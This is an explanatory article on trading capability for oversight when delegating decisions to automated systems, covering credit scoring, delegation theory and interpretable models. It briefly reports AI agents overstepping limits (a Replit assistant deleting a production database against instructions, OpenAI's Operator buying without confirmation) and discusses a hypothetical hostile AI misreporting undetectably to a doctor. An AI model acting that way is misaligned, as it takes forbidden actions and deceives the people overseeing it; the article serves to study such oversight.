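# Deliberately limiting capability when delegating authority to automated systems

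## What limiting an automated system means

A lender that wants software to decide loan applications may have a choice of two programs. One is a ten-line scorecard. Each line assigns points based on one fact about the applicant, such as years in the present job or payments missed in the past year, and the program approves anyone whose total passes a cut-off. A clerk could reproduce every decision by hand. The other program is a statistical model that weighs hundreds of facts in combination. It makes fewer mistakes, but nobody at the lender, including the people who built it, can say why it turned down a particular applicant. A lender that picks the scorecard deliberately gives up some accuracy to get a system it can understand.

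Delegation means giving a person or system the authority to make decisions on one's behalf. The overseer gives this authority, and the delegate receives it. An overseer can limit an automated delegate by choosing a simpler system over a more capable one, or by using the more capable system and restricting what it is allowed to do.

The German credit bureau SCHUFA made a choice much like the lender's when it introduced a new credit score in 2026. The score runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria, so that consumers can work out their own totals. The old method used about 250 data points, according to the law firm PwC Legal. A consumer with no defaults, collection proceedings or other payment disruptions now gets 264 points for that alone. SCHUFA says it made the change mainly because the previous scores dated from 2016 and because people want to see and control the data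 that companies hold on them. Its explanation of the new score does not compare its accuracy with that of the old ones, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the simpler score is less accurate, or by how much.

Lenders have been slow to switch to the new score. SCHUFA reports that by mid-2026 about a quarter of the companies that had used its old industry scores were using the new one, as were eight of its hundred largest customers. This is weak evidence about what lenders prefer, since a bank generally needs its supervisor's approval to switch and the transition runs to the end of 2028.

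### Properties that vary separately

Capability is what a system can do, whether or not it is allowed to. Authority is what it may do without further approval. Predictability is how well an overseer can tell in advance what the system will do, including where it will fail. A system is opaque, or a "black box", when people cannot tell why it produced an output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps its workings secret. Auditability is how well an outsider can determine what a system did, why, and whether it followed the rules.

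A system's capability and its authority can vary separately, so they don't form a single scale from simple and safe to clever and risky. Suppose an AI agent, meaning an AI model that plans and carries out actions through software tools, succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an agent may be a useful assistant when a person approves each output, yet be unacceptable running on its own. The agent has the same capability in both jobs but more authority in the second.

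Even a simple ten-line scorecard is opaque to applicants if the lender keeps it secret. A similar issue arose in September 2026, when reporters from the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that the German bureau had other assessments alongside its readable score. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that they found a separate mortgage score, offered to lenders since summer 2025 and used about 300 times a week, and a pool of 40 criteria from which some large customers can draw data. The bureau replies that it never promised to offer only one score.

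A readable system can also surprise the people it scores. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), analysed advice-centre cases from March to May 2026 in which consumers reported that their scores had dropped, some sharply, during the change of system, with no apparent change in their behaviour. People who go to advice centres are not a representative sample, and any new formula will change some scores. Still, being able to recompute a score afterwards did not help these consumers foresee the drop.

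Auditing a system requires records as well as readable rules. If the lender uses a scorecard but throws the applications away, an inspector can't check whether anyone applied its rules. A full log of an opaque model's inputs and outputs lets the inspector establish what the model did and test whether it refused one group of applicants more often than another, even without learning why.

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether more capable AI agents are also more predictable, as people may assume. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because an overseer knows what to expect of it. An agent that succeeds in half its runs scores 0, and one that succeeds in 90% of them scores 0.64.

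They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets, one of general assistance and one of simulated customer service. Accuracy rose quickly over those two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and uses a different one each time. But newer models estimated their own chances of being right more accurately, and the most capable models broke the fewest rules. Although the tests covered only two sets of tasks, they show that an overseer cannot infer a model's consistency from its accuracy.

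The same gap appears in some of the strongest models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% (ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Part of the drop is due to multiplication, since four independent tries at 97% all succeed only about 89% of the time. The five models still had the ability to answer correctly, as each found a right answer in every family when given four tries.

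The 86% figure is not a forecast of how often these models would fail at office work. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five trial models got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The questions also require only a single reply, whereas an agent has to take many steps in a row.

### Harm before correction

Whether a readable system is worth some lost accuracy depends partly on what happens when a system goes wrong. The harm a faulty system does before anyone corrects it is a product of four factors:

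harm before correction = decisions per hour × error rate × harm per error × hours until someone stops it

This equation is true by definition. It is useful because an overseer can try to change each factor. Suppose the lender's software makes 1,000 decisions an hour and each error costs £50. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| System | Errors per hour | Cost per hour | Hours until someone stops it | Harm before correction |
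|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, 1% errors | 10 | £500 | 2 | £1,000 |
| Opaque, 0.5% errors | 5 | £250 | 10 | £2,500 |
| Opaque, 0.5% errors, fault found sooner | 5 | £250 | 2 | £500 |

The opaque system makes half as many errors per hour but does two and a half times the harm, because its fault runs five times as long. If staff find both faults equally fast, the opaque system does half as much harm. The break-even point is four hours. More generally, the readable system does less harm only when the ratio of the two detection times is larger than the ratio of the two error rates, which here is two to one. The arithmetic doesn't show that people find faults faster in systems they can read, which would need separate evidence.

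The identity also leaves out errors that no correction will remove. Even when nothing is broken, every lender refuses some people who would have repaid and accepts some who will not. If the opaque model's everyday error rate were also half a percentage point lower than the scorecard's, it would save £250 an hour in ordinary running and within six hours would recover the extra £1,500 lost in its long fault. On these numbers, a lender whose systems seldom break, and never badly, has little reason to prefer the scorecard. The case for the scorecard gets stronger as faults become more frequent, larger or harder to notice.

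The £50 cost per error is an average, which could come from a thousand errors of £50 each or from 999 harmless errors and one that costs £50,000. The second pattern may be closer to the truth for AI agents, since *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most of their failures as benign and some as catastrophic. In the table, the readable system makes 20 errors before someone stops it and the opaque one makes 50. If one error in a thousand costs £50,000 and the rest cost nothing, either system will most likely cause no loss, but the chance of a £50,000 loss is about 2% for the readable system and 5% for the opaque one. An overseer who could not survive that loss should give those percentages more weight than the averages.

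Rabanser and colleagues face the same difficulty with their safety score, which multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a constraint by the expected severity of the violation. They leave this score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise look reliable.

### Kinds of limit

A limit on the form of the model restricts the overseer to systems that people can follow, called interpretable models, as when the lender allows only a short scorecard. The limit is meant to help staff notice a fault sooner, and so stop it sooner. It may raise the error rate, though the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such models often lose little or no accuracy.

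The lender could instead keep the accurate model and limit the size of its actions, letting it approve loans of up to £5,000 and leaving anything larger to a person. This caps the loss from any single wrong approval at £5,000, even if the error comes from a fault nobody foresaw, but it does little about a long run of small errors. A limit can also apply to types of action. For example, a customer-service agent may be allowed to look up a booking but not to issue a refund. Either kind of limit can be hard, meaning that it blocks the action, or soft, meaning that it only warns the user, who can override it.

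A limit on running time acts on the last factor. The lender might have the software stop every two hours until a member of staff has checked a sample of its decisions. In the example above, this would reduce the opaque model's harm from £2,500 to £500 if the check found the fault. The check may well miss it, because at an error rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 100 decisions contains no errors about 61% of the time. Stock exchanges use stops that do not depend on anyone noticing a problem. These stops, called circuit breakers, halt trading automatically when prices fall past a preset threshold.

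Limits on irreversible steps let the system decide freely but hold back any action that nobody could undo. Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply people can undo the effects of a decision. The lender can let its model approve loans at any hour but wait until the next morning to release the money, which gives staff the night to cancel a mistaken approval. If they catch an error in time, the lender only has to send the applicant an awkward letter. However, the delay also makes every honest borrower wait until morning for the money.

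As of late 2026, AI agents change code, manage databases and run long workflows unattended, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This makes the choice of whether to limit their capability more pressing, because an overseer who delegates a whole day's work no longer approves each step, and the most capable model may not do the work the same way twice.

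Companies can limit an agent by restricting its permissions, so that it has access to fewer files, accounts and commands than it could use. A written instruction is a much weaker limit. Rabanser and colleagues cite two agents that had the access to do things they weren't authorized to do. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data on which a service runs, despite instructions forbidding it. Operator, an OpenAI agent, made a purchase without getting the user's confirmation.

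## When an overseer should forbid complex models: the theory of delegation

A banking regulator could forbid complex models outright and require every lender to use a short scorecard. Economists have a theory that helps to decide when such a ban is worthwhile. It concerns a delegate who knows more than the overseer but wants something slightly different. (Economists call the overseer the principal and the delegate the agent.)

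### Restricting the choices

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the problem in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). Suppose a bank lets a loan officer decide how much to lend to each customer. The best amount for the bank is equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £10,000, and only the officer knows it. The officer always wants to lend £1,000 more than that. The bank cannot use pay to change what the officer wants, so it can only decide in advance which amounts to permit. The officer then chooses the permitted amount they like best.

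If the bank permits every amount, each loan is £1,000 too large. If it fixes one amount for everyone, the best choice is £5,000, but this ignores what the officer knows and misses the right amount by £2,500 on average. Holmström's solution is a cap. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the condition for setting it: the cap should equal the average right amount for the customers whose loans it restricts. Here the best cap is £9,000, because the officer reaches it whenever the right amount is £8,000 or more, and amounts between £8,000 and £10,000 average £9,000.

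On a scale from 0 to 1, the best cap is 1 − *b*, where *b* is the bias, so the cap falls as the bias grows. Once the bias reaches half the scale, the bank does best to fix a single amount. When the bias is small, the cap reduces the bank's loss only slightly. If that loss grows with the square of each error, as Holmström assumed, the £9,000 cap removes about 13% of the loss under full discretion, while fixing a single amount would cause more than eight times the loss under full discretion.

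Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, work out the best set of permitted decisions for more general preferences. An unbroken range is best when the two parties want similar enough things. Otherwise, the overseer may gain by ruling out some middle options. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, give a courtroom example. Jurors reluctant to end without a verdict may compromise by convicting on a lesser charge when the evidence on the serious one is unclear. Judges therefore instruct them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that specific offence, which rules out the compromise.

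All of this assumes that the overseer can tell whether the delegate stayed within the permitted set. A bank can easily check the size of a loan, but a regulator has a much harder time checking a scoring model with hundreds of inputs.

### A regulator who cannot read the model

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) adapts the theory to this case. The delegate is a lender that chooses a scoring model, a rule that predicts every possible applicant's chance of repayment. The overseer is a regulator that finds the model opaque and sees only a short description of it.

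Blattner and colleagues solve a version in which the description is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables, which is the weighted sum of those variables that comes closest to reproducing the scores. They call this an explanation, although it summarises the model's outputs and does not show how the model produced them.

The regulator first decides which variables the description must cover and what weight each must have. The lender then studies its data and builds the model it prefers among those that fit the required description. Blattner and colleagues show that the lender follows the regulator's wishes in the part of the model that the description covers and its own preferences in the rest.

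The regulator can instead allow only simple models, here weighted sums of a few variables. It can read all of a simple model, so it can in effect dictate the model. Banning complex models therefore gives the regulator full control, but the resulting model is less accurate than a complex one, which the regulator could control only partly through a description. Blattner and colleagues isolate this trade-off by assuming that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does and lacks only the ability to read a complex model in full.

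### The condition for a ban

Let *L*(*x*) be the score that the lender would ideally give an applicant with characteristics *x*, and *R*(*x*) the score that the regulator would ideally give. For any function *g*, define its leftover as the average squared error that remains after the best simple description of it:

leftover(*g*) = min over weights *β* of the average of (*g*(*x*) − *β*·*x*)²

The regulator does better by allowing complex models, with a constraint on their description, exactly when

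leftover(*L* − *R*) < leftover(*R*)

The left side is the disagreement between lender and regulator that the description does not capture. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that no simple model can reproduce. The two sides may use different variables. Restricting the lender to simple models can be best only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe simply than the disagreement between the two parties.

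A small example shows both outcomes. Its variables come from Blattner and colleagues, but the numbers are invented. Two facts about an applicant matter: whether they have defaulted before, and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. Half of applicants have defaulted, half have such a credit line, and the two facts are unrelated. The lender and the regulator agree on how to treat past defaults. The regulator can take in only one variable and chooses past default, so that is the only variable a simple model can use or a description can cover.

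In the first case, the regulator thinks a credit line should raise an applicant's score by 10 points out of 100, and the lender would raise it by 14. A simple model leaves out the credit line, so it scores people who have one 5 points too low and everyone else 5 points too high, for a squared error of 25. The lender's complex model, with its average score held to the regulator's level, puts people with a credit line 7 points above the average and the others 7 points below. The regulator wanted 5 points each way, so every score is off by 2. The squared error is only 4, so the regulator should allow the complex model.

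In the second case, the regulator worries that people with these credit lines would default more often in a recession, so it wants to subtract 4 points. The lender cares more about ordinary times and adds 10. The simple model is then off by 2 points (a squared error of 4) and the complex model by 7 (a squared error of 49), so the regulator should forbid the complex model.

| | Regulator's ideal effect | Lender's ideal effect | Squared error, simple model | Squared error, complex model with past default described | Squared error, complex model with credit line described |
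|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | +10 | +14 | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| Second case | −4 | +10 | 4 | 49 | 0 |

If one disputed variable is outside the description, the complex model is better for the regulator whenever the regulator's preferred effect for that variable has the same sign as the lender's and is more than half as large. The two can therefore disagree quite a lot before a ban is better for the regulator.

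The last column of the table further weakens the case for a ban. If the regulator asks about the credit line instead of past default, it can dictate the only thing in dispute, and the error falls to zero in both cases. The ban did better in the second case only because the regulator was asking about the wrong variable.

Blattner and colleagues call a description "targeted" if it covers the variables that best capture the disagreement, and "agnostic" if it covers those that best summarise the model as a whole. They prove that the targeted description is the best one for the regulator. For example, if the regulator objects to differences in average scores between racial groups, it should ask about the variables that best predict an applicant's group, even if other variables predict default better. A ban can beat a targeted description only if the disagreement is spread over more variables than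 the description can hold and the regulator's own ideal is fairly simple.

Simplicity can also create a conflict where none existed. Suppose a hospital and a software vendor agree on how each patient's risk depends on their medical history, but the vendor built its model for a younger population. A flexible model with enough data gets the risk right for every kind of patient, so both parties want the same one. A simple model has to be less accurate for some kinds of patient, and the hospital and the vendor would disagree about which ones.

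### A test on credit files

Blattner and colleagues tried the two policies on American credit-bureau data. They took about 300,000 files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012, built models on 80% of them and tested the models on the rest. The models used up to 518 variables to predict whether a borrower would go two years without defaulting. The complex models were boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The simple models were weighted sums of five variables, and the descriptions of the complex models also covered five. The researchers inferred each borrower's race and ethnicity from their name and address. No real lender or regulator took part, so the results show what lenders and regulators would choose if they behaved as the theory assumes.

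The first simulated regulator aimed to reduce the gap in average scores between minority applicants and others. The table also shows the gap in approval rates when the lender approves every applicant whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in average score (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
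| Complex, general description | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted description | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

The targeted description almost eliminated the approval gap, and the model still predicted default better than either simple model. The general description focused on past trouble with debts, while the targeted one included variables about access to credit and use of it, such as the average limit on a borrower's cards.

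The simple models closed about 2.8 and 3.6 percentage points of the original 4.55-point gap, more than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction gives the reduction as only 1.0 points, but in the results 1.0 is the gap that remains under the regulator's simple model. This regulator set out to reduce the gap in average scores, which was slightly smaller under its simple model than under the targeted complex model. However, the simple model's prediction error was about 11% higher.

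Constraining the complex model also eliminated more than half of its lead in accuracy over the lender's simple model.

A weighted sum of all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to the boosted trees' 0.0934, so most of the simple models' loss of accuracy came from the limit of five variables. A formula with 518 terms is hard to read, however, and the complex models kept their advantage when Blattner and colleagues allowed ten or twenty variables. The test did not include other kinds of readable model, so it does not show that readable models must be as inaccurate as the five-variable ones.

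The second simulated regulator cared only about how well the scores would predict default in a recession. To represent the recession, the researchers added 50,000 people whose recent card applications had failed, and assumed that all of them would default in bad times and none in good times. The lender's unconstrained complex model had a recession error of 0.178, slightly worse than the 0.175 of the regulator's simple model, so this regulator would have been wrong to allow complex models without constraint. Imposing either description reduced the error to about 0.156. Targeting made little difference, because the variables that predict default in general also identify the people most at risk in a recession.

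Blattner and colleagues conclude that the lender gains too, which is true if the alternative is a simple model that the regulator dictates. The simulated lender gives the recession a weight of 20%, which makes its error about 0.131 with the targeted description and 0.142 with the regulator's simple model. But if the lender could choose its own simple model, its error would be 0.123, and it would prefer the ban.

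### What the result depends on

A targeted description requires the regulator to know where its interests and the lender's diverge. It may know this when the dispute is about fairness between groups, but a lender can also cut corners in ways nobody has thought to look for. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, suggest checking the pattern of a model's errors for clues. A lender might wrongly refuse good borrowers far more often than it wrongly accepts bad ones, or make many more mistakes about one group than another. Lenders can disclose these error rates without revealing how the model works. Under the proposal, a strong imbalance would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the lender could rebut by justifying the pattern.

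This is a sensible way to start an investigation, but in lending the evidence is incomplete, because nobody finds out whether the people a lender refused would have repaid. The test on credit files has the same limitation, since its repayment data covered only people who had been able to open a card. A regulator could also wait for defaults and fine lenders whose models turn out badly. Blattner and colleagues point out that this evidence comes late and that a bad choice is hard to tell from bad luck.

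The description must also be faithful to the model. In the theory, it is faithful in what it covers, because the regulator computes it from the scores of the lender's own model. That requires the regulator to run the model, or at least to see its scores for a representative set of applicants. Auditors without such access sometimes build a stand-in that imitates the system and then explain the stand-in. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) revisits one such audit, in which the news organisation The Markup studied Amazon's product recommendations. Several stand-ins predicted Amazon's choices about equally well, yet a standard explanation method gave contradictory accounts of two of them. Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models are unfaithful in general.

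Finally, the lender may adapt to the audit. The theory accounts for some of this, since it assumes the lender pursues its own interests within the constraint. Shifting weight from a variable in the description to a closely related one outside it doesn't evade the audit, because the scores still vary with the first variable and the regression detects this. But the theory also assumes that the lender cannot submit one model for inspection and use another, or choose which description the regulator sees.

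The second of these is a practical concern with counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant the smallest change that would have altered the decision. There are many ways to generate and rank them, so a provider can pick the most flattering one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes calls for standards and audits to stop providers from tailoring explanations. In Blattner and colleagues' proposed scheme, the regulator chooses the description, which prevents this kind of selection by the provider.

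### When the divergence is unknown

A regulator that does not know exactly what the lender wants can still use the condition if it knows the most they could disagree by. In the earlier example, the regulator wants a credit line to add 10 points, and the simple model gives a squared error of 25 whatever the lender wants. The complex model does no worse as long as the lender's preferred effect is within 10 points of the regulator's. If the regulator is confident of that, it can allow the complex model.

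A small chance of a large disagreement can make a ban the better choice. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the lender would add 14 points, for an error of 4, and a 10% chance that it would add 40, for an error of 225. The expected error from allowing the complex model is 26.1, so the ban is slightly better, even though the complex model would be much better nine times out of ten.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an overseer that does not know how often different circumstances arise and wants to limit its loss in the worst of them. The paper finds that Holmström's cap no longer helps. Under the £9,000 cap, some customers still receive £1,000 too much, so the worst case is as bad as with no cap. If the overseer must use a fixed rule, it should give the delegate full discretion when the bias is at most half the scale and no discretion when it is larger.

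A partly random rule does better. With a bias of £5,000, the bank could fix the loan at £2,500 with probability one third and otherwise let the officer choose between £5,000 and £10,000. This would cut the bank's worst expected loss by a quarter, though it might have trouble defending such a lottery to its customers. He and colleagues also show that an overseer that knows only an upper limit on the bias should use the rule designed for that limit.

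The overseer may instead be unsure which second-best option the delegate would choose once a rule blocks its favourite. In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) find that this uncertainty favours simple limits, such as a range with no gaps, because a more elaborate rule gives the delegate more ways to exploit it. The same uncertainty can also justify giving the delegate more discretion. In an example from their 2025 slides on *Robust Delegation*, the overseer wants to respond to circumstances in the same direction as the delegate, but less strongly. If the overseer's ideal response is more than half as strong as the delegate's, it should allow everything, and if it is less than half, it should fix the decision in advance. The credit-line example has the same threshold. However, these results concern simple limits on decisions, and a complex model can operate under a simple limit.

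*Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that an overseer sufficiently averse to large errors should set the same cap for all delegates, even when their biases differ. A less cautious overseer does better by letting delegates choose between a capped range and a set that allows more extreme decisions but forbids those in the middle.

When a delegate makes many decisions, the overseer can limit the total rather than each decision. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) shows that rankings, budgets and quotas can protect an overseer that does not know the delegate's preferences. Suppose a bank tells its officers to approve exactly 800 of every 1,000 applicants. A generous officer and a strict one would both refuse the 200 they think least likely to repay, so their difference in generosity would not affect the outcome. The quota would not stop an officer from favouring friends.

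*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) applies this kind of theory directly to AI systems. It finds that an overseer can reasonably delegate particular types of problem to a moderately misaligned AI if the AI is accurate enough or can do enough that the overseer cannot, but that delegating everything requires much more trust.

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that is either entirely on the overseer's side or entirely against it. A doctor knows that a risky treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. Without further information, the doctor treats nobody. The doctor then gives the AI a new fact about each patient, which splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. In both the best and worst cases, the 40% group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI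 reports this, but a hostile AI reports that two thirds of the 60% group need treatment and nobody else does. This matches the known total of 40%, so the doctor cannot detect the lie and treats the whole 60% group, harming all of them.

If a correct treatment does as much good as a wrong one does harm, relying on the AI in this way beats ignoring it only when the doctor gives the best case a weight of more than 60%. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting the share of patients whose treatment the AI can affect. Suppose only 25% of patients need the treatment and the doctor gives the AI only one fact, which separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. A hostile AI can then cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients, though an aligned one can also help at most 1%. The limit depends on the doctor already knowing that most patients should go untreated. If half of all patients need treatment,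 a hostile AI can use the same fact to get the 99% group treated instead.

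## Models simple enough to read, and what they cost in accuracy

In Blattner and colleagues' test on credit files, the readable models were weighted sums of five variables, and they predicted default less accurately than the complex models. Other kinds of readable models lose less accuracy, and on many datasets they lose almost none. On some datasets, though, simple models do far worse than opaque ones, and no readable model is available for open-ended work such as writing software.

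### Rule lists and scorecards

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a clerk or a program reads from the top, stopping at the first one that fits. A lender's list might refuse anyone who has missed three payments in the past year, then approve anyone who has held the same job for five years, and refuse everyone else. Software can learn such a list from past loans, but it could go on adding rules for as long as each one corrected a few more cases. Designers therefore attach a penalty to every rule. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines the best list *f* as the one with the lowest value of

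share of past cases that *f* gets wrong + *λ* × number of rules in *f*

*λ* is the largest increase in error that the designer will accept to have one rule fewer. Suppose *λ* is 1%, and the best lists of two, three and four rules get 22%, 20.5% and 20% of cases wrong. Adding 1% for each rule gives totals of 24%, 23.5% and 24%, so the software picks the list of three rules. A fourth rule would reduce the error by only half a percentage point, which is less than *λ*.

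Finding the best list is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. Older methods add one condition at a time and then prune, and Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. CORELS, a program that Rudin helped develop, uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists without checking each one. It found the best list for a set of Florida criminal records in less than a minute. That list had three rules and predicted new arrests about as accurately as the commercial system COMPAS.

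Software can learn a scorecard in much the same way. It chooses a whole number of points for each fact, say between −10 and 10, and gives most facts zero. If *s* is an applicant's total, and *y* is 1 for a past borrower who repaid and −1 for one who did not, the software minimises

average of log(1 + exp(−*y* × *s*)) + *λ* × number of facts with non-zero points

The first term is small when borrowers who repaid have high totals and those who defaulted have low ones. With only 20 candidate facts, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ ways to assign the points. A common shortcut is to fit the weights without restriction and then round them, but Rudin says this tends to give inaccurate scorecards. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a medical scorecard by hand. Newer software can solve the full problem within minutes when the number of facts is moderate.

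### One curve per input

A generalised additive model replaces each line of the scorecard with a curve. For inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, the formula is

score = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₘ(*x*ₘ)

Here *β*₀ is a starting value, and each *f* is a curve that the software learns from data. A curve can bend or change direction, so the model could predict higher risk for both very young and very old applicants. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. The table shows one prediction, with invented numbers.

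| Input | Applicant's value | Height of the curve there |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | +1.5 |
| Income | £28,000 | +0.4 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −1.2 |
| Years in present job | 3 | +0.1 |
| Total score | – | +0.8 |

A score of 0.8 means a 69% chance of repayment. If the curve for missed payments is +0.3 at zero, the same applicant with no missed payments would score 2.3, which means a 91% chance. Both figures describe exactly what the model does, because the model consists only of the starting value and the curves.

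*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) presented the first large comparison of methods for fitting these curves. It describes additive models as more accurate than simple linear ones but still easy to read, because they contain no interactions between inputs. In the example, two missed payments lower the score by the same amount whatever the applicant earns. This is a weakness when the effect of one input depends on another, so later versions add terms of the form *f*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) for chosen pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as contour maps. One widely used method, the explainable boosting machine, builds the curves and maps from many small decision trees.

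### The case against explaining opaque models

A lender could instead keep an opaque model and use a second program to explain it, for example by fitting a short rule list to the model's decisions. Rudin argues that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the model in every case, the lender could discard the model and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants cannot tell whether it is wrong for them.

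A second program built to explain a model can closely match its predictions and still be wrong about how it works, because the two may reach the same outputs from different inputs. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history alone, and both are correlated with race. An explanation that used race could reproduce most of the predictions, and readers would wrongly conclude that the model used race too. Rudin suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions" instead.

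A regulator can still use a summary to constrain a lender's model as a whole, as in Blattner and colleagues' scheme. The summary doesn't need to give the true reason for any single refusal to serve that purpose. Rudin's objection is much stronger when a lender gives an applicant the summary as the reason for a decision, or when staff rely on it to find a fault.

Rudin also claims that readable models are often as accurate as unreadable ones. This applies mainly to structured data, meaning tables in which each column is meaningful by itself, such as age or income. Readability may improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can spot mistakes in the data behind it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the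 results, correcting the data and trying again. Benchmarks on fixed datasets cannot measure this benefit, but the evidence for it here is one team's experience.

Rudin argues that a short model could match a far more complex one because data are limited. A lender has records of only so many loans, and many different models fit those records about equally well. Researchers call the nearly best models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. Rudin suspects large sets are common, because methods as different as neural networks and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees) often perform similarly on the same data.

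By this argument, a good readable model probably exists, but it isn't guaranteed. If an outcome depends on many inputs acting together, every model with close to the best accuracy may be complicated. Two models with the same overall accuracy can also disagree about a particular applicant, so a refusal may depend on which good model the lender happened to choose. Choosing a readable model doesn't remove this luck, but it lets the applicant see the rule that decided the case.

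Rudin suggests a rule for high-stakes decisions: nobody should use an opaque model where a readable one performs equally well. This is narrower than the ban on complex models in the theory of delegation, and it should not reduce accuracy. But it is hard to show that no equally accurate readable model exists. A failed search may only mean that nobody searched well, and a company that earns money from a secret model has little reason to search hard. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule, under which anyone introducing an opaque model would have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A buyer could then judge whether the difference in accuracy is worth paying for.

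### How much accuracy simple models lose

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. They did 68,500 runs, searching widely for each method's best settings and repeatedly testing the models on data held back from training. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability on such data, so a model need not be opaque to be highly accurate. However, a lender still cannot assume that an additive model will match the best opaque one on the lender's own records.

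The loss varies widely across datasets. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares two simple methods, decision trees and logistic regression, with several opaque ones on seven datasets. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The table shows macro F1 scores for the simple methods and for XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the model's assignments to that class that are correct with the share of the class's true members that the model finds. Macro F1 is the average over all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. A perfect model scores 1.

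| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | XGBoost's lead over the better simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn (customers who leave) | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Credit_g (credit risk) | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Adult (income level) | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spambase (junk email) | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car (ratings of cars) | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
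| Covertype (type of forest) | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Gesture (phases of a gesture) | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

On the first four datasets, the better simple model scores within 0.04 of XGBoost, and XGBoost's two smallest leads are no larger than the variation between test runs, which reached 0.032. Logistic regression does much worse on the car ratings, but a decision tree nearly matches XGBoost there, so the problem is the weighted sum rather than readability. On the gesture data, both simple methods do badly. The table may also overstate how well readable trees perform on large datasets, because a tree that sorts 581,000 patches of forest may have far more branches than anyone could follow. But Elhadri and colleagues did not test additive models, which might have closed some of the gaps.

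The paper proposes a neural network that scores 0.634 on the gesture data, almost the same as XGBoost, and calls it fully interpretable. The network's final step is a weighted sum of learned features, and a second program describes each feature with a short rule. But a single prediction uses an average of 32 active features on the gesture data and 115 on the forest data. The rules are also incomplete. Those listed for the income data each cover between 24% and 82% of the relevant cases. The rules are therefore partial explanations of an opaque network, which Rudin warned against, and the paper itself acknowledges that they are post-hoc and not always complete.

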